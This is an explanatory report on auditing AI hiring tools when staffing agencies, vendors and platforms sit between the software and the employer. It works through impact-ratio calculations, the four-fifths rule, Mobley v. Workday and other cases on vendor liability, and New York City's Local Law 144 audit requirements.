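# Auditing AI When a Business Stands Between the Vendor and the Decision

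## The businesses in the chain and what a bias audit measures

A bias audit of a hiring tool is an independent calculation of how the tool's results differ between groups of applicants, usually defined by sex and race. Employers use these tools to screen résumés, score recorded interviews and rank candidates, often before a recruiter has read any applications. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) report that there are over 250 commercial products. New York City has required bias audits of some of these tools since July 2023, and in Mobley v. Workday a rejected applicant is suing a software company instead of the employers. Both the law and the lawsuit are complicated because employers seldom build these tools and often don't run them either.

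### One application, five businesses

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a developer trains a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model (such as a large language model) that other companies build products on. A vendor builds a résumé screener on the model and sells it. A staffing agency uses the screener to find workers for other businesses, including Client A, a warehouse operator, and Client B, a hospital chain. The agency is an intermediary because it runs the vendor's software on behalf of the client employers.

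A woman applies through the agency's website to be a shift supervisor at Client A. She uploads a résumé and answers, or skips, a voluntary question about her race and sex. The vendor's software converts the résumé to plain text and puts it in a prompt, the written instructions that go to the model, along with job criteria that a recruiter at the agency had entered. The model gives her a score of 72 out of 100, which clears the agency's cut-off of 70 for this job. But fourteen other applicants scored higher and the agency has agreed to send Client A ten names, so Client A never hears of her.

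The agency also considers her for a scheduling job at Client B. The criteria are different, so the same résumé scores 88, and the agency sends her name to the client third on its list. A manager at Client B interviews four people and hires one of the others.

She missed the two jobs for different reasons. At Client B, a manager made the decision. At Client A, the model's training, the vendor's prompt and the recruiter's criteria determined her rank, and a limit of ten names then excluded her. Prompts, criteria, cut-off scores and similar settings make up the tool's configuration. Changing any of them can change who gets an interview, even if the model stays the same.

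The table lists what each business in this example controls and which records it would normally have. Contracts can move almost any entry from one business to another.

| Business | What it controls | Scores | Applicants' race and sex | Whom the client hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training of the foundation model | No | No | No |
| Vendor | The prompt, the scoring scale, software updates | Often, if the scores pass through its servers | Seldom | No |
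| Staffing agency | Job criteria, cut-off score, number of names sent | Yes | Yes, for applicants who answer | Usually, for candidates it sent |
| Clients A and B | Requirements of the job, final choice | Only for candidates they receive | Only for people they ask themselves | Yes, each for its own jobs |

No party in the table has all the records. The vendor knows the product best but tends to know least about the people who go through it. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that vendors may lack reliable demographic data, or any legal right to use applicants' data in developing their models. Client A knows whom it hired but has no record of the people the agency held back, so it cannot tell whether the screening was even-handed. An outside auditor starts with none of these records and has to ask for each.

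The column on race and sex depends partly on federal rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), which enforces US job-discrimination law, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under these guidelines, each "user" of a selection procedure is supposed to keep records that show its effect by race, sex and ethnic group. On June 24, 2026, the White House office that reviews federal paperwork extended its approval of this record-keeping to June 2029. DirectEmployers (2026) advises federal contractors to keep asking applicants to identify themselves. Even so, *Auditing the Audits* (2025), a study by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues of the audits that companies published under New York's law, found that missing race or sex information was the norm.

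### Who runs the tool

In the simplest arrangement, the client licenses the screener and runs it itself, without a staffing agency. Client A would then set its own cut-off and hold its applicants' records, so one business could compare everyone who applied with everyone who advanced. It still could not inspect the model or the vendor's code. According to Sharma and Molamohammadi, vendors often give employers high-level summaries instead of detailed documentation.

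When an agency stands in the middle, it takes over the settings and the applicant records, and the client keeps only the job description and the final choice. This makes the word "deployer", which means whoever uses a system on people, harder to apply. Sharma and Molamohammadi use "employer" and "deployer" interchangeably, and their table of who controls what has a single row for deployers, which is reasonable when the employer operates the tool. In the example, though, the agency operates it and Client A acts on the results, so either or both could be the deployer.

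Job platforms rank applicants for thousands of employers at once. A platform may write the ranking software, run it and store the applications, which makes it both vendor and intermediary. An employer that posts a job there sees an ordered list and perhaps a few filters. Sharma and Molamohammadi name LinkedIn and Indeed as platforms that control applicant data employers need for their audits but have no obligation to share it. An employer using a platform may have less information than Client A has with its agency, because a client can write terms into its contract with a staffing firm, but few employers can bargain with a large platform.

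In practice, employers and agencies combine these arrangements. An agency may find candidates on a platform that has already ranked them, score them again with a vendor's screener, and send those who pass to a client that runs its own video-interview tool.

### From a disparity to a ratio

Most bias audits borrow their measure from the American law of disparate impact. An employer's practice has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended that result. The EEOC's *Select Issues*, a question-and-answer document on hiring algorithms, gives the example of a physical agility test for all applicants that screens out more women than men.

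In a lawsuit, the court typically first asks whether the practice produces a disparity by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. If it does, the employer may show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the court asks whether an alternative would serve about as well and exclude fewer people from the affected group. The usual bias audit addresses only the first question. An auditor can report a large gap between men and women without learning whether the screener picks good shift supervisors.

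The gap itself takes two divisions to express. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the agency for supervisor jobs at Client A, and the agency's screening moves 50 of the men and 40 of the women forward. Each group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who move forward:

- men: 50 / 100 = 0.50
- women: 40 / 100 = 0.40

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Men have the highest rate here, 0.50, so their impact ratio is 0.50 / 0.50 = 1. For women it is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

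The benchmark is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines. Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, another term for disparate impact, and generally do not regard a rate above four-fifths that way. The women's ratio of 0.80 is exactly four-fifths, which the rule does not address. Had 39 women advanced instead of 40, the ratio would have been 0.78, which agencies would generally regard as evidence of adverse impact. In the EEOC's example in *Select Issues*, 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants pass a personality test, which gives rates of 60% and 30% and a ratio of 0.50, well below four-fifths.

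### A rule of thumb

Sharma and Molamohammadi overstate the four-fifths rule's status when they describe it as a legally established standard. In *Select Issues*, the EEOC called it "merely a rule of thumb" and warned that it might not accept compliance with the rule as proof that a procedure is lawful. Under the guidelines, a ratio above 0.80 may still count as adverse impact if the gap is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct has discouraged one group from applying. A ratio below 0.80 may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive has brought in an unusual pool of applicants.

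In the example, with 100 people in each group, a difference of ten selections would occur by chance about one time in six even if the screening favored neither sex. Now suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, and the selection rates are 50% for men and 45% for women. The ratio is 0.90, well above the 0.80 threshold, but chance would almost never produce a gap that wide in groups that large. An auditor who reported only whether each ratio passed 0.80 would flag some small pools where the gap arose by chance, and would miss the gap in the large pool, where 500 fewer women were selected than would have been at the men's rate.

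The legal standing of the guidelines is in doubt. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal opinions to the executive branch, concluded that they embody an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans job discrimination. In announcing the opinion, the Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. The EEOC had asked for the opinion. National Law Review reported that the agency's regulatory agenda lists the rescission of the guidelines, and according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal is at the White House for review. No final rescission had appeared by early December 2026. *Select Issues* is no longer on the agency's website, according to a separate National Law Review article, but archived copies exist.

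None of this removes disparate impact from Title VII. Congress added it to the statute in 1991, and *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (Daily Report, 2026) points out that only Congress or the Supreme Court can take it out. It predicts that plaintiffs will keep relying on statistics about selection outcomes. New York's audit law requires the impact ratio whatever happens to the federal guidelines, and it sets no passing mark, 0.80 or otherwise. For an auditor, the four-fifths line is therefore a convention for deciding which gaps to examine more closely. A business that treats it as a pass mark is relying on a standard that courts don't have to accept.

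### One tool, several ratios

An impact ratio also applies to a particular stage and setting, and a chain of businesses has many of each. In the example of 200 applicants, 50 men and 40 women advanced at the agency's cut-off of 70, a ratio of 0.80. If the agency had set the cut-off at 85 and 20 men and 10 women had cleared it, the ratio would be 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50. Only the cut-off, which someone at the agency enters on a settings page, differs between the two calculations; the model, prompt and résumés are the same. Gerchick and colleagues note that employers commonly set different thresholds for the same tool.

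For tools that give scores, New York's rule adds a ratio of scoring rates. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median of everyone in the sample. If 52 of the men and 48 of the women fall in the upper half, the ratio is 0.48 / 0.52, or about 0.92. So the same 200 scores yield 0.92 at the median, 0.80 at one cut-off and 0.50 at a stricter one. All three ratios are correct, but only those at the cut-offs correspond to a decision that someone at the agency might make, and even these leave out the limit of ten names and the manager who does the hiring.

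The federal guidelines start with the "bottom line", the result of the total selection process for a job. If that result shows no adverse impact, federal agencies usually do not examine the components of the process. In the example, finding the bottom line would mean counting everyone who applied to the agency for Client A's jobs and everyone Client A hired. The agency has the list of applicants, and Client A has the list of hires.

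### Duty, data and the power to change the tool

If somebody does assemble the figures and the ratio for women at Client A comes out at 0.50, several things could have caused it. The model may score certain career histories lower, the vendor's prompt may penalize gaps in employment, the recruiter may require night shifts that the job hardly involves, or the cut-off may be too strict. Sharma and Molamohammadi add that parts that are harmless individually can still discriminate in combination, such as a résumé parser, a ranking algorithm and an employer's cut-off that each appear unbiased alone. Their example is an illustration and not a measured result, since their method is a literature review and a reading of statutes, but it is plausible given how far a cut-off alone can move the ratio.

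Finding the cause does not give anyone the power to remove it. The agency can lower the cut-off immediately, but it cannot edit the vendor's prompt. The vendor can, but may not want to because its other customers are content with the prompt. Neither can retrain the model. Client A can complain or leave. Sharma and Molamohammadi use the term "remediation convolution" for this situation, in which one party is legally responsible for acting, another has technical control, and nothing obliges them to coordinate.

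If a court or city inspector holds Client A responsible, Client A will need the agency's records to learn whether there is a problem and the vendor's engineers to fix it. Client A may have a contract with only one of those two businesses.

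## Working out who is legally answerable for the decision

The woman whose name never reached Client A might suspect that the screening worked against women. To sue under federal law, she needs a defendant that the law covers. Title VII, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) prohibit discrimination by employers, employment agencies and agents of employers. Software vendors, job platforms and model developers are not listed, so each is answerable under these statutes only if it fits one of those three categories. A business can fit more than one.

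### Employer, employment agency or agent

A key ruling on how the descriptions apply to hiring software is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), in which Judge Rita Lin allowed part of Derek Mobley's lawsuit against the software company Workday to go ahead. She worked from these definitions:

- An employer is a person in an industry affecting commerce who has at least fifteen employees (twenty under the ADEA) in twenty or more weeks of the current or previous year.
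- An employment agency is a person who regularly undertakes, paid or unpaid, to procure employees for an employer. Title VII and the ADA also include a person who regularly procures work opportunities for employees. The ADEA does not.
- An agent has no definition in the statutes, but "employer" includes "any agent" of a covered employer. Several appeals courts have applied the term to outside firms to which an employer has handed one of its traditional functions, such as hiring or firing.

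The prohibitions also differ. An employer may not refuse to hire someone because of a protected trait, while an employment agency may not fail or refuse to refer someone because of one.

Client A and Client B are employers, and recruiting through an agency doesn't change that. Judge Lin cited a 1978 footnote in which the Supreme Court said that an employer cannot avoid its responsibilities by delegating a discriminatory program to another company. However, Title VII would not cover a client with only ten employees. It would probably not cover a vendor that worked only for clients of that size either, because it covers an employer's agents only if it covers the employer.

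The staffing agency can fit all three descriptions. It procures employees when it finds shift supervisors for a warehouse operator, and when it sends ten names it declines to refer everyone else. If it puts the supervisor on its own payroll, it is also her employer, and if Client A has handed it the first round of selection, it may be Client A's agent. In its 1997 enforcement guidance on staffing firms, the EEOC said that a firm could be liable for discriminatory assignments on several of these grounds, even if the client had demanded them, and that the client could be liable too. The EEOC has withdrawn other guidance since January 2025, so a business should confirm that the 1997 document is still in force before relying on it. The statutory ban on discriminatory refusals to refer people applies whether or not the guidance is in force.

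The ban on discrimination by employment agencies may not cover disparate impact, which is what bias audits measure. Workday argued in Mobley's case that Title VII and the ADA do not allow disparate-impact claims against employment agencies, and Judge Lin did not need to decide the question. If Workday is right, an applicant who can show an impact ratio of 0.50 but cannot show intent to discriminate would have to sue the staffing agency as an employer or as Client A's agent.

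A job platform comes closest to being an employment agency when it shows openings to job seekers. Judge Lin noted that Mobley had not alleged this of Workday. He found jobs himself on sites such as LinkedIn, then followed a link to a Workday page on the employer's website. Her reasoning suggests that a platform that recommends jobs could qualify under Title VII and the ADA, although no platform was a defendant and she did not rule on one. Under the ADEA, a plaintiff would have to show that the platform finds workers for employers. A platform that ranks or filters applicants for an employer could also be that employer's agent, for the same reasons a vendor could.

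### Mobley's first attempt

Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. According to his complaint, he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and every one of them turned him down. He applied for a customer-service job at Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. On February 21, 2023, he sued Workday, but none of the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability.

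Judge Lin dismissed the complaint on January 19, 2024 and gave Mobley a chance to amend it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that she found too few facts to make Workday an employment agency, an agent or an indirect employer, meaning a company that interferes with someone's chances of working for another. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2024) adds that Mobley had not shown that Workday was "procuring" anyone. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), she also found the disparate-impact claim too vague because it was unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory." That is hard for a rejected applicant to find out when several businesses are involved, because she sees only the rejection.

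Mobley filed an amended complaint in February 2024, with details of individual applications. In April the EEOC, a federal agency, supported him in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024), which it filed as an outside party to help the court. The EEOC argued that Workday was both an employment agency, because such agencies do screening and referral, and an agent of its customers, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*.

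### The July 2024 ruling

On July 12, 2024, Judge Lin accepted the agent theory and rejected the employment-agency theory. Her analysis of the agent theory started from the words "any agent" and from appeals-court decisions in other parts of the country. In one of these, *Spirt* (1982), the Second Circuit held a company that administered retirement benefits liable as an agent because the employer had delegated responsibility for benefits to it. The company had used mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. Mobley's case therefore depended on which function Workday's customers had delegated. Mobley alleged that the software rejected some applicants and recommended others for interviews, and Judge Lin regarded both as central to hiring. The middle-of-the-night rejections made it plausible that no person had been involved.

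She saw no reason to treat software differently from people. Otherwise the administrator in *Spirt* could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that paid women less, instead of doing the calculations itself.

Workday's lawyers had argued at the hearing that agents could not be liable in their own right. Judge Lin held that they had raised this too late, but answered it anyway. The lawyers relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind her court, refused to hold individual supervisors liable as agents. The Ninth Circuit wanted to protect people with limited resources, and reasoned that an employer that is itself liable will make sure its staff follow the law. Neither reason fit Workday, which was not a person of limited means, and no one had alleged that its customers tightly controlled its tools. The lawyers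 also argued that agent liability would make the term "employment agency" redundant. Judge Lin replied that an employment agency finds candidates, whereas an agent carries out the employer's own functions, so a business can be one without being the other.

The judge had also asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers that don't know it does this. Workday's counsel acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Without agent liability, then, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. The employers could still face disparate-impact claims, which don't require intent, but the vendor, the only party that knew, would not be liable.

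The employment-agency theory failed because Judge Lin took "procure" to mean finding workers, which does not include screening people who have already applied. Mobley's contact with Workday began only after he had decided to apply, so she dismissed the theory for good. But a vendor that adds new features may move toward the definition of an employment agency without meaning to. In 2024 Workday bought HiredScore, whose Fetch feature suggests people for open jobs, which is closer to finding candidates than scoring a résumé is.

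Judge Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. Mobley may ask to bring those claims back if evidence of intent emerges. She allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. Workday objected that its tools varied from customer to customer, but she found it plausible that they shared a discriminatory component, given more than 100 rejections across many industries.

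### From a spreadsheet to an agent

Under the ruling, a vendor is not an agent if its product plays no part in deciding whom to hire. For example, if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and rejects everyone over forty, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider that delivers the rejections is an agent.

The résumé screener in the example chain does some of each. If the recruiter enters a rule that rejects anyone without a forklift license, the software applies it mechanically, and the vendor resembles the maker of the spreadsheet. But when the model reads a résumé and returns a 72, the vendor's prompt and the model's training have shaped the judgment, and the vendor resembles Workday. The agency chose the cut-off of 70 and the limit of ten names, so an applicant who scored 72 and missed the shortlist would have to show how much of the result came from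 the score.

The example also differs from Mobley's case in that Workday's customers were the employers themselves, while this vendor sells to a staffing agency and may have no contract with Client A. Under all three statutes, an employment agency "includes an agent of such a person", so the vendor might be covered as the staffing agency's agent. It would then have an employment agency's duties, though it is unsettled whether disparate impact applies to employment agencies. A plaintiff could also argue that the vendor is indirectly Client A's agent. Judge Lin has not ruled on either argument because Mobley's facts did not require it.

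### One lawsuit for many employers

On May 16, 2025, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). Unlike in a class action, people must sign up to join a collective action. Preliminary certification only means that applicants receive a notice inviting them to join, so the standard of proof is low, close to asking whether the allegations are plausible.

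The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations." That phrase has three parts:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

One of the features at issue, Candidate Skills Match, compares a job posting with an application and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday said it did not recommend anyone. Judge Lin answered that a "low" rating could count as a denied recommendation and told the parties to work out what would count as one.

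Workday also pointed out that employers choose whether to turn the AI features on. The judge replied that the definition already excludes applicants whose employers left them off and applicants whom the software screened only by criteria the employer selected. A lack of disparity in some employers' results would not defeat the case either, because the plaintiffs could try to prove the net effect of a single system across all employers. She left the question of whether it is a single system to a later stage with more evidence.

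Accounts of the case differ on what the often-repeated figure of 1.1 billion applications represents. Chang, whose essay on the agent theory is discussed below, describes the applications as processed, but Judge Lin's order quotes Workday as stating that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" during the period. Judge Lin called this a rough estimate that ignored the limits in the collective's definition. The figure counts applications, not people, and includes applications to employers that used no AI features, so it measures neither the size of the collective nor the number of people the software rejected.

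In July 2025 Judge Lin ruled that the collective also included applicants screened with HiredScore's features, even though Workday had acquired HiredScore after Mobley sued (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims*, 2025). That December, the court approved the plan for notifying applicants.

### The 2026 rulings

Workday next argued that the ADEA lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact, as the full Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held. On March 6, 2026, Judge Lin disagreed, following a 2017 decision from her own court. HR Dive (2026) reports that she dismissed some of the California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Bussing summed up the order as "not much, carry on". That is fair as to its immediate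 effect, but the disagreement among the appeals courts matters a good deal because the only group certified so far consists entirely of job applicants with age claims.

In May the plaintiffs lost two disputes over evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* describes the ruling by Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler. She held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Workday's contracts let it produce that data under a court order, but she held that this did not amount to control over it. Some customers that had received subpoenas for the same records had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

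The plaintiffs did better on June 22, when Judge Lin let their amended claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the plaintiffs had alleged Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Workday contended that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable. Judge Lin relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision under which an agent is directly liable for regulated activity it carries out on an employer's behalf. An applicant suing under California law therefore does not need to win against Client A to hold the vendor liable. Judge Lin struck a separate theory, which the plaintiffs had added without permission, that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools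 on its own job applicants.

In early July, Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age question to the Ninth Circuit immediately. According to *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026), her reason was that an appeal at that stage would not bring the case materially closer to its end. A trial judge's rulings do not bind other courts, so until an appeals court takes up the case, vendors elsewhere can treat her reasoning as a warning but not as settled law.

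### Workday's case against group claims

By September 2026 the plaintiffs were seeking to bring class actions as well, and BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported a hearing scheduled for March 2027. On November 10, Workday filed an opposition to the proposed classes, which would cover race, sex, age and disability, and a separate request that Judge Lin break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Neither filing contains court findings. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the main arguments in both, crediting a Reuters report.

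Workday says it is a vendor and made none of the decisions the plaintiffs challenge. It argues that each customer turns on and configures the features and that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so whether Workday acted as an agent would have to be judged job by job. The three features at issue (Candidate Skills Match, Fetch, and Spotlight, which scores how well an application fits an opening) came from two companies that used different training data. For most of the people who joined the collective, Workday sees no evidence that its AI ever scored them.

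Workday also argues that applicants report the same outcome, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had enabled one of the features. The plaintiffs' declarations describe applications to 112 employers that had enabled one and nearly 500 that had not. These figures do not show how widely Workday's customers use the features, because the declarations cover only about 600 of its more than 11,500 customer organizations.

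Identical outcomes do not show that the feature was harmless, because most applications fail everywhere, with or without AI. Suppose that at employers with the feature off, 10% of younger applicants and 9% of older ones advance, an impact ratio of 0.90. With the feature on, the figures are 10% and 6%, a ratio of 0.60. Older applicants would do much worse under the feature, but at least nine in ten of them would be turned down or hear nothing in either case, and their individual accounts would sound the same. For the same reason, the plaintiffs cannot use accounts of rejection to show that the feature was harmful.

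Only a comparison of rates by age could do that, and Workday says the data exchanged in the lawsuit contains no ages. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age and declined to give an opinion on causation. The May ruling on customers' records may partly explain the gap. In 2025 Judge Lin thought graduation years and work history might stand in for age when deciding whom to notify. Rough estimates are good enough for that purpose, but a disparate impact calculation needs to place people on the correct side of forty, and errors would blur any difference between the groups.

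Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, each member can still pursue an individual claim, though few could afford to analyze the software alone.

### Whether the agent theory will last

The federal government has moved away from its earlier support for Mobley's position. The EEOC took *Select Issues* off its website on January 27, 2025. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In December the Justice Department deleted disparate-impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal funds. The Supreme Court had already held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that courts may not defer to an agency's reading of a statute just because the statute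 is ambiguous. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that the EEOC had cited guidance in Mobley's case that it later deleted.

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), an essay in the Stanford Law Review Online, argues that the agent theory never depended on any of this. Title VII leaves "agent" undefined. In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court held that when Congress uses a term with a settled common-law meaning, courts should presume it intended that meaning. Chang takes the meaning of "agent" from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of the common law. A principal must agree that someone will act on its behalf and under its control, and that person must agree or carry out the work. If this argument is right, *Loper Bright* helps Mobley, because it directs judges to the text and the ordinary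 tools for reading it.

The argument is strong on whether a vendor can be an "agent". Judge Lin relied on the statutes and earlier cases, and an executive order to federal agencies does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. But this only establishes whom an applicant can sue, and the applicant also needs a claim. Under Title VII, she has one as long as the 1991 provision on disparate impact stands. Under the ADEA, whether she has one depends on the disputed reading that Judge Lin adopted in March. Chang also suggests that the EEOC's 2024 brief can still persuade courts. That is weaker support, because courts weigh an agency's view partly by whether the agency has stuck to it.

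The main objection a vendor can raise is that employers cannot inspect its decision rules or supervise them as they run, so it is an independent contractor and not an agent. Chang replies that the common law requires a right of control, which a principal may have without using it, and that a person can be an agent even if the principal has no say over the agent's professional judgment. Employers keep such a right over a screener because they can cancel the contract, turn features off, audit the results and override them. They hand over only the moment-to-moment screening. Chang calls this "Functional Control Inversion" and attributes the underlying idea to Judge Lin.

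Judge Lin focused on the function that customers delegated. She discussed control mainly when distinguishing *Miller*, where it mattered that Workday's tools were not alleged to be under customers' tight control. A vendor may be an independent contractor if customers have too little control, but it starts to look like the maker of a spreadsheet if they have too much. Workday's insistence that customers configure everything therefore helps the plaintiffs by supplying evidence of the control that the common law requires, but hurts them by suggesting that the decisions belonged to the customers.

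For Chang, whether a vendor is an agent depends on how much weight its software's output carries in practice. A vendor whose software rejects people before anyone has seen their files is an agent, while one that supplies a database with no scoring is not. If the software only recommends, the test is whether recruiters follow the recommendation almost every time. At the staffing agency, the useful evidence would be how often recruiters have put forward someone who scored under 70. If they almost never have, their freedom to do so has little practical effect.

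This test gives some support to Workday's argument that agency varies from job to job. One customer's recruiters may read every application while another's read only the top ten on the ranked list. The vendor could then be an agent for the second customer but not the first, even though both use the same software. Judge Lin avoided this difficulty in 2025 by treating the recommendation system itself as the common policy. Workday is in effect asking her to decide in March whether that approach holds up against evidence of how recruiters behaved.

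The theory has firmer support in California. Regulations that took effect there in October 2025 define an agent to include anyone acting for an employer, "directly or indirectly", in a function the employer traditionally performs, including through an automated decision system. The words "directly or indirectly" could cover a vendor that sells to a staffing agency and never deals with Client A. Chang presents the regulations, Judge Lin's ruling and the plaintiffs' latest complaint as three independent sources that agree. The complaint is hardly independent, since the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote it after the ruling and had good reason to follow it. The regulations carry more weight because they have legal force of their own.

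### A claim that needs no agent

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* took a different approach, suing a recruiting-software company under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law on investigative consumer reports. Both laws regulate companies that compile reports about people for purposes such as hiring. They filed the suit on January 20, 2026, in the Superior Court of Contra Costa County, California. According to HR Dive, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathered personal information from unverified outside sources, without applicants' knowledge or consent, and ranked applicants by their "likelihood of success". HR Dive described the case as ongoing at the end of March 2026.

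Under this theory, a plaintiff need not show a disparity between groups or prove that anyone was an agent. The federal act requires a reporting company to follow reasonable procedures to keep its reports accurate. An employer must tell the applicant that it will obtain a report, get her written permission, and give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. Chang reasonably infers that counsel chose these laws because Eightfold only makes recommendations to recruiters, which makes it harder to portray as an agent.

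The theory is easiest to apply to a vendor that collects information about applicants from other sources. It is less clear whether it covers a screener that reads only the résumé the applicant submitted, and the *Kistler* allegations do not resolve this. A company could pass a bias audit with every impact ratio above 0.80 and still lose such a case, because the audit does not test whether the information was accurate or whether applicants agreed to its use.

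### Each party's exposure

These cases apply least to the developer. Chang argues that a company is not an agent if it only publishes a model's weights and the employer runs the model itself, because the employer has delegated nothing to it. When a vendor pays to use a developer's hosted model, the developer's contract is with the vendor, so a plaintiff would have to argue that a hiring function had passed from the employer to the developer through every business in between.

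Contracts can shift the cost of a judgment from one business to another, but they do not determine whom an applicant may sue. The table covers discrimination claims, except where it mentions consumer reporting.

| Party | How the law reaches it | How settled |
|---|---|---|
| Client employer | As an employer, including for screening it delegates | Well settled under Title VII. Courts disagree on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims over age |
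| Staffing agency | As an employment agency; as an employer of workers on its payroll; possibly as the client's agent | Duty to refer without discrimination is settled. Disparate-impact claims against it as an employment agency are in dispute |
| Job platform | Possibly as an employment agency, if it brings jobs and workers together; possibly as an agent, if it ranks or filters | Not decided in *Mobley* |
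| Vendor selling to employers | As an agent, if its software takes part in selection; under consumer-reporting law, if it compiles reports on applicants | Agent theory accepted by one federal trial judge and not yet reviewed on appeal; firmer in California. *Kistler* tests the consumer-reporting theory |
| Vendor selling to a staffing agency | Possibly as the agent of the staffing agency or, indirectly, of the client | Not decided in *Mobley*; California's wording is broader |
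| Developer | Possibly as an agent, if a hiring function has passed down to it | Untested; Chang argues against liability for publishers of open models |

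## Working out who must audit under the law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires businesses that use hiring software to audit it, while none of the statutes that Derek Mobley sued under does. The city council passed the law in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. Because the duty falls on the businesses that use a tool, a vendor can face years of litigation as an agent without being required to audit under the city's law.

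### Tools that need an audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits an employer or employment agency from screening people with an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. An AEDT is a process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, and is used to "substantially assist or replace" someone's discretion. The statute exempts tools such as spreadsheets, calculators and junk-mail filters.

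DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrowed this definition. The software must make a prediction or classification, and a computer must have at least partly determined which inputs matter, and how much, to make the output more accurate. A recruiter's rule that rejects anyone without a forklift license fails this test, as does software that only turns a PDF into plain text. The vendor's screener in the example passes because the woman's score of 72 is a prediction of her fit for the job, made by a model whose parameters came from training.

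The rule also limits "substantially assist or replace" to three kinds of use:

- The user relies on the output alone.
- The user gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The user lets the output overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

The agency's cut-off of 70 fits the first description, because an applicant who scores 69 is rejected regardless of anything else about them. Suppose the agency instead ranked people by a weighted total. If the score counted for 40%, a recruiter's rating for 30% and experience for 30%, the screener would be an AEDT. If the score and the rating each counted for 40% and experience for 20%, it would not be, unless the agency also used the score to overrule someone's judgment. The same product can therefore need an audit at one agency and not at another, and the vendor can't tell where it needs one without knowing how each customer uses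 it.

### Audit, summary and notice

An independent auditor must do the audit. The rule disqualifies anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone with a job or a significant financial interest at the vendor or at a business that uses it. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for a tool that selects or classifies people, and uses scoring rates instead of selection rates for a tool that scores them. The auditor must compare the sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women and white men. The auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still report the group's numbers. The audit must also include the number of people left out because their race or sex was unknown.

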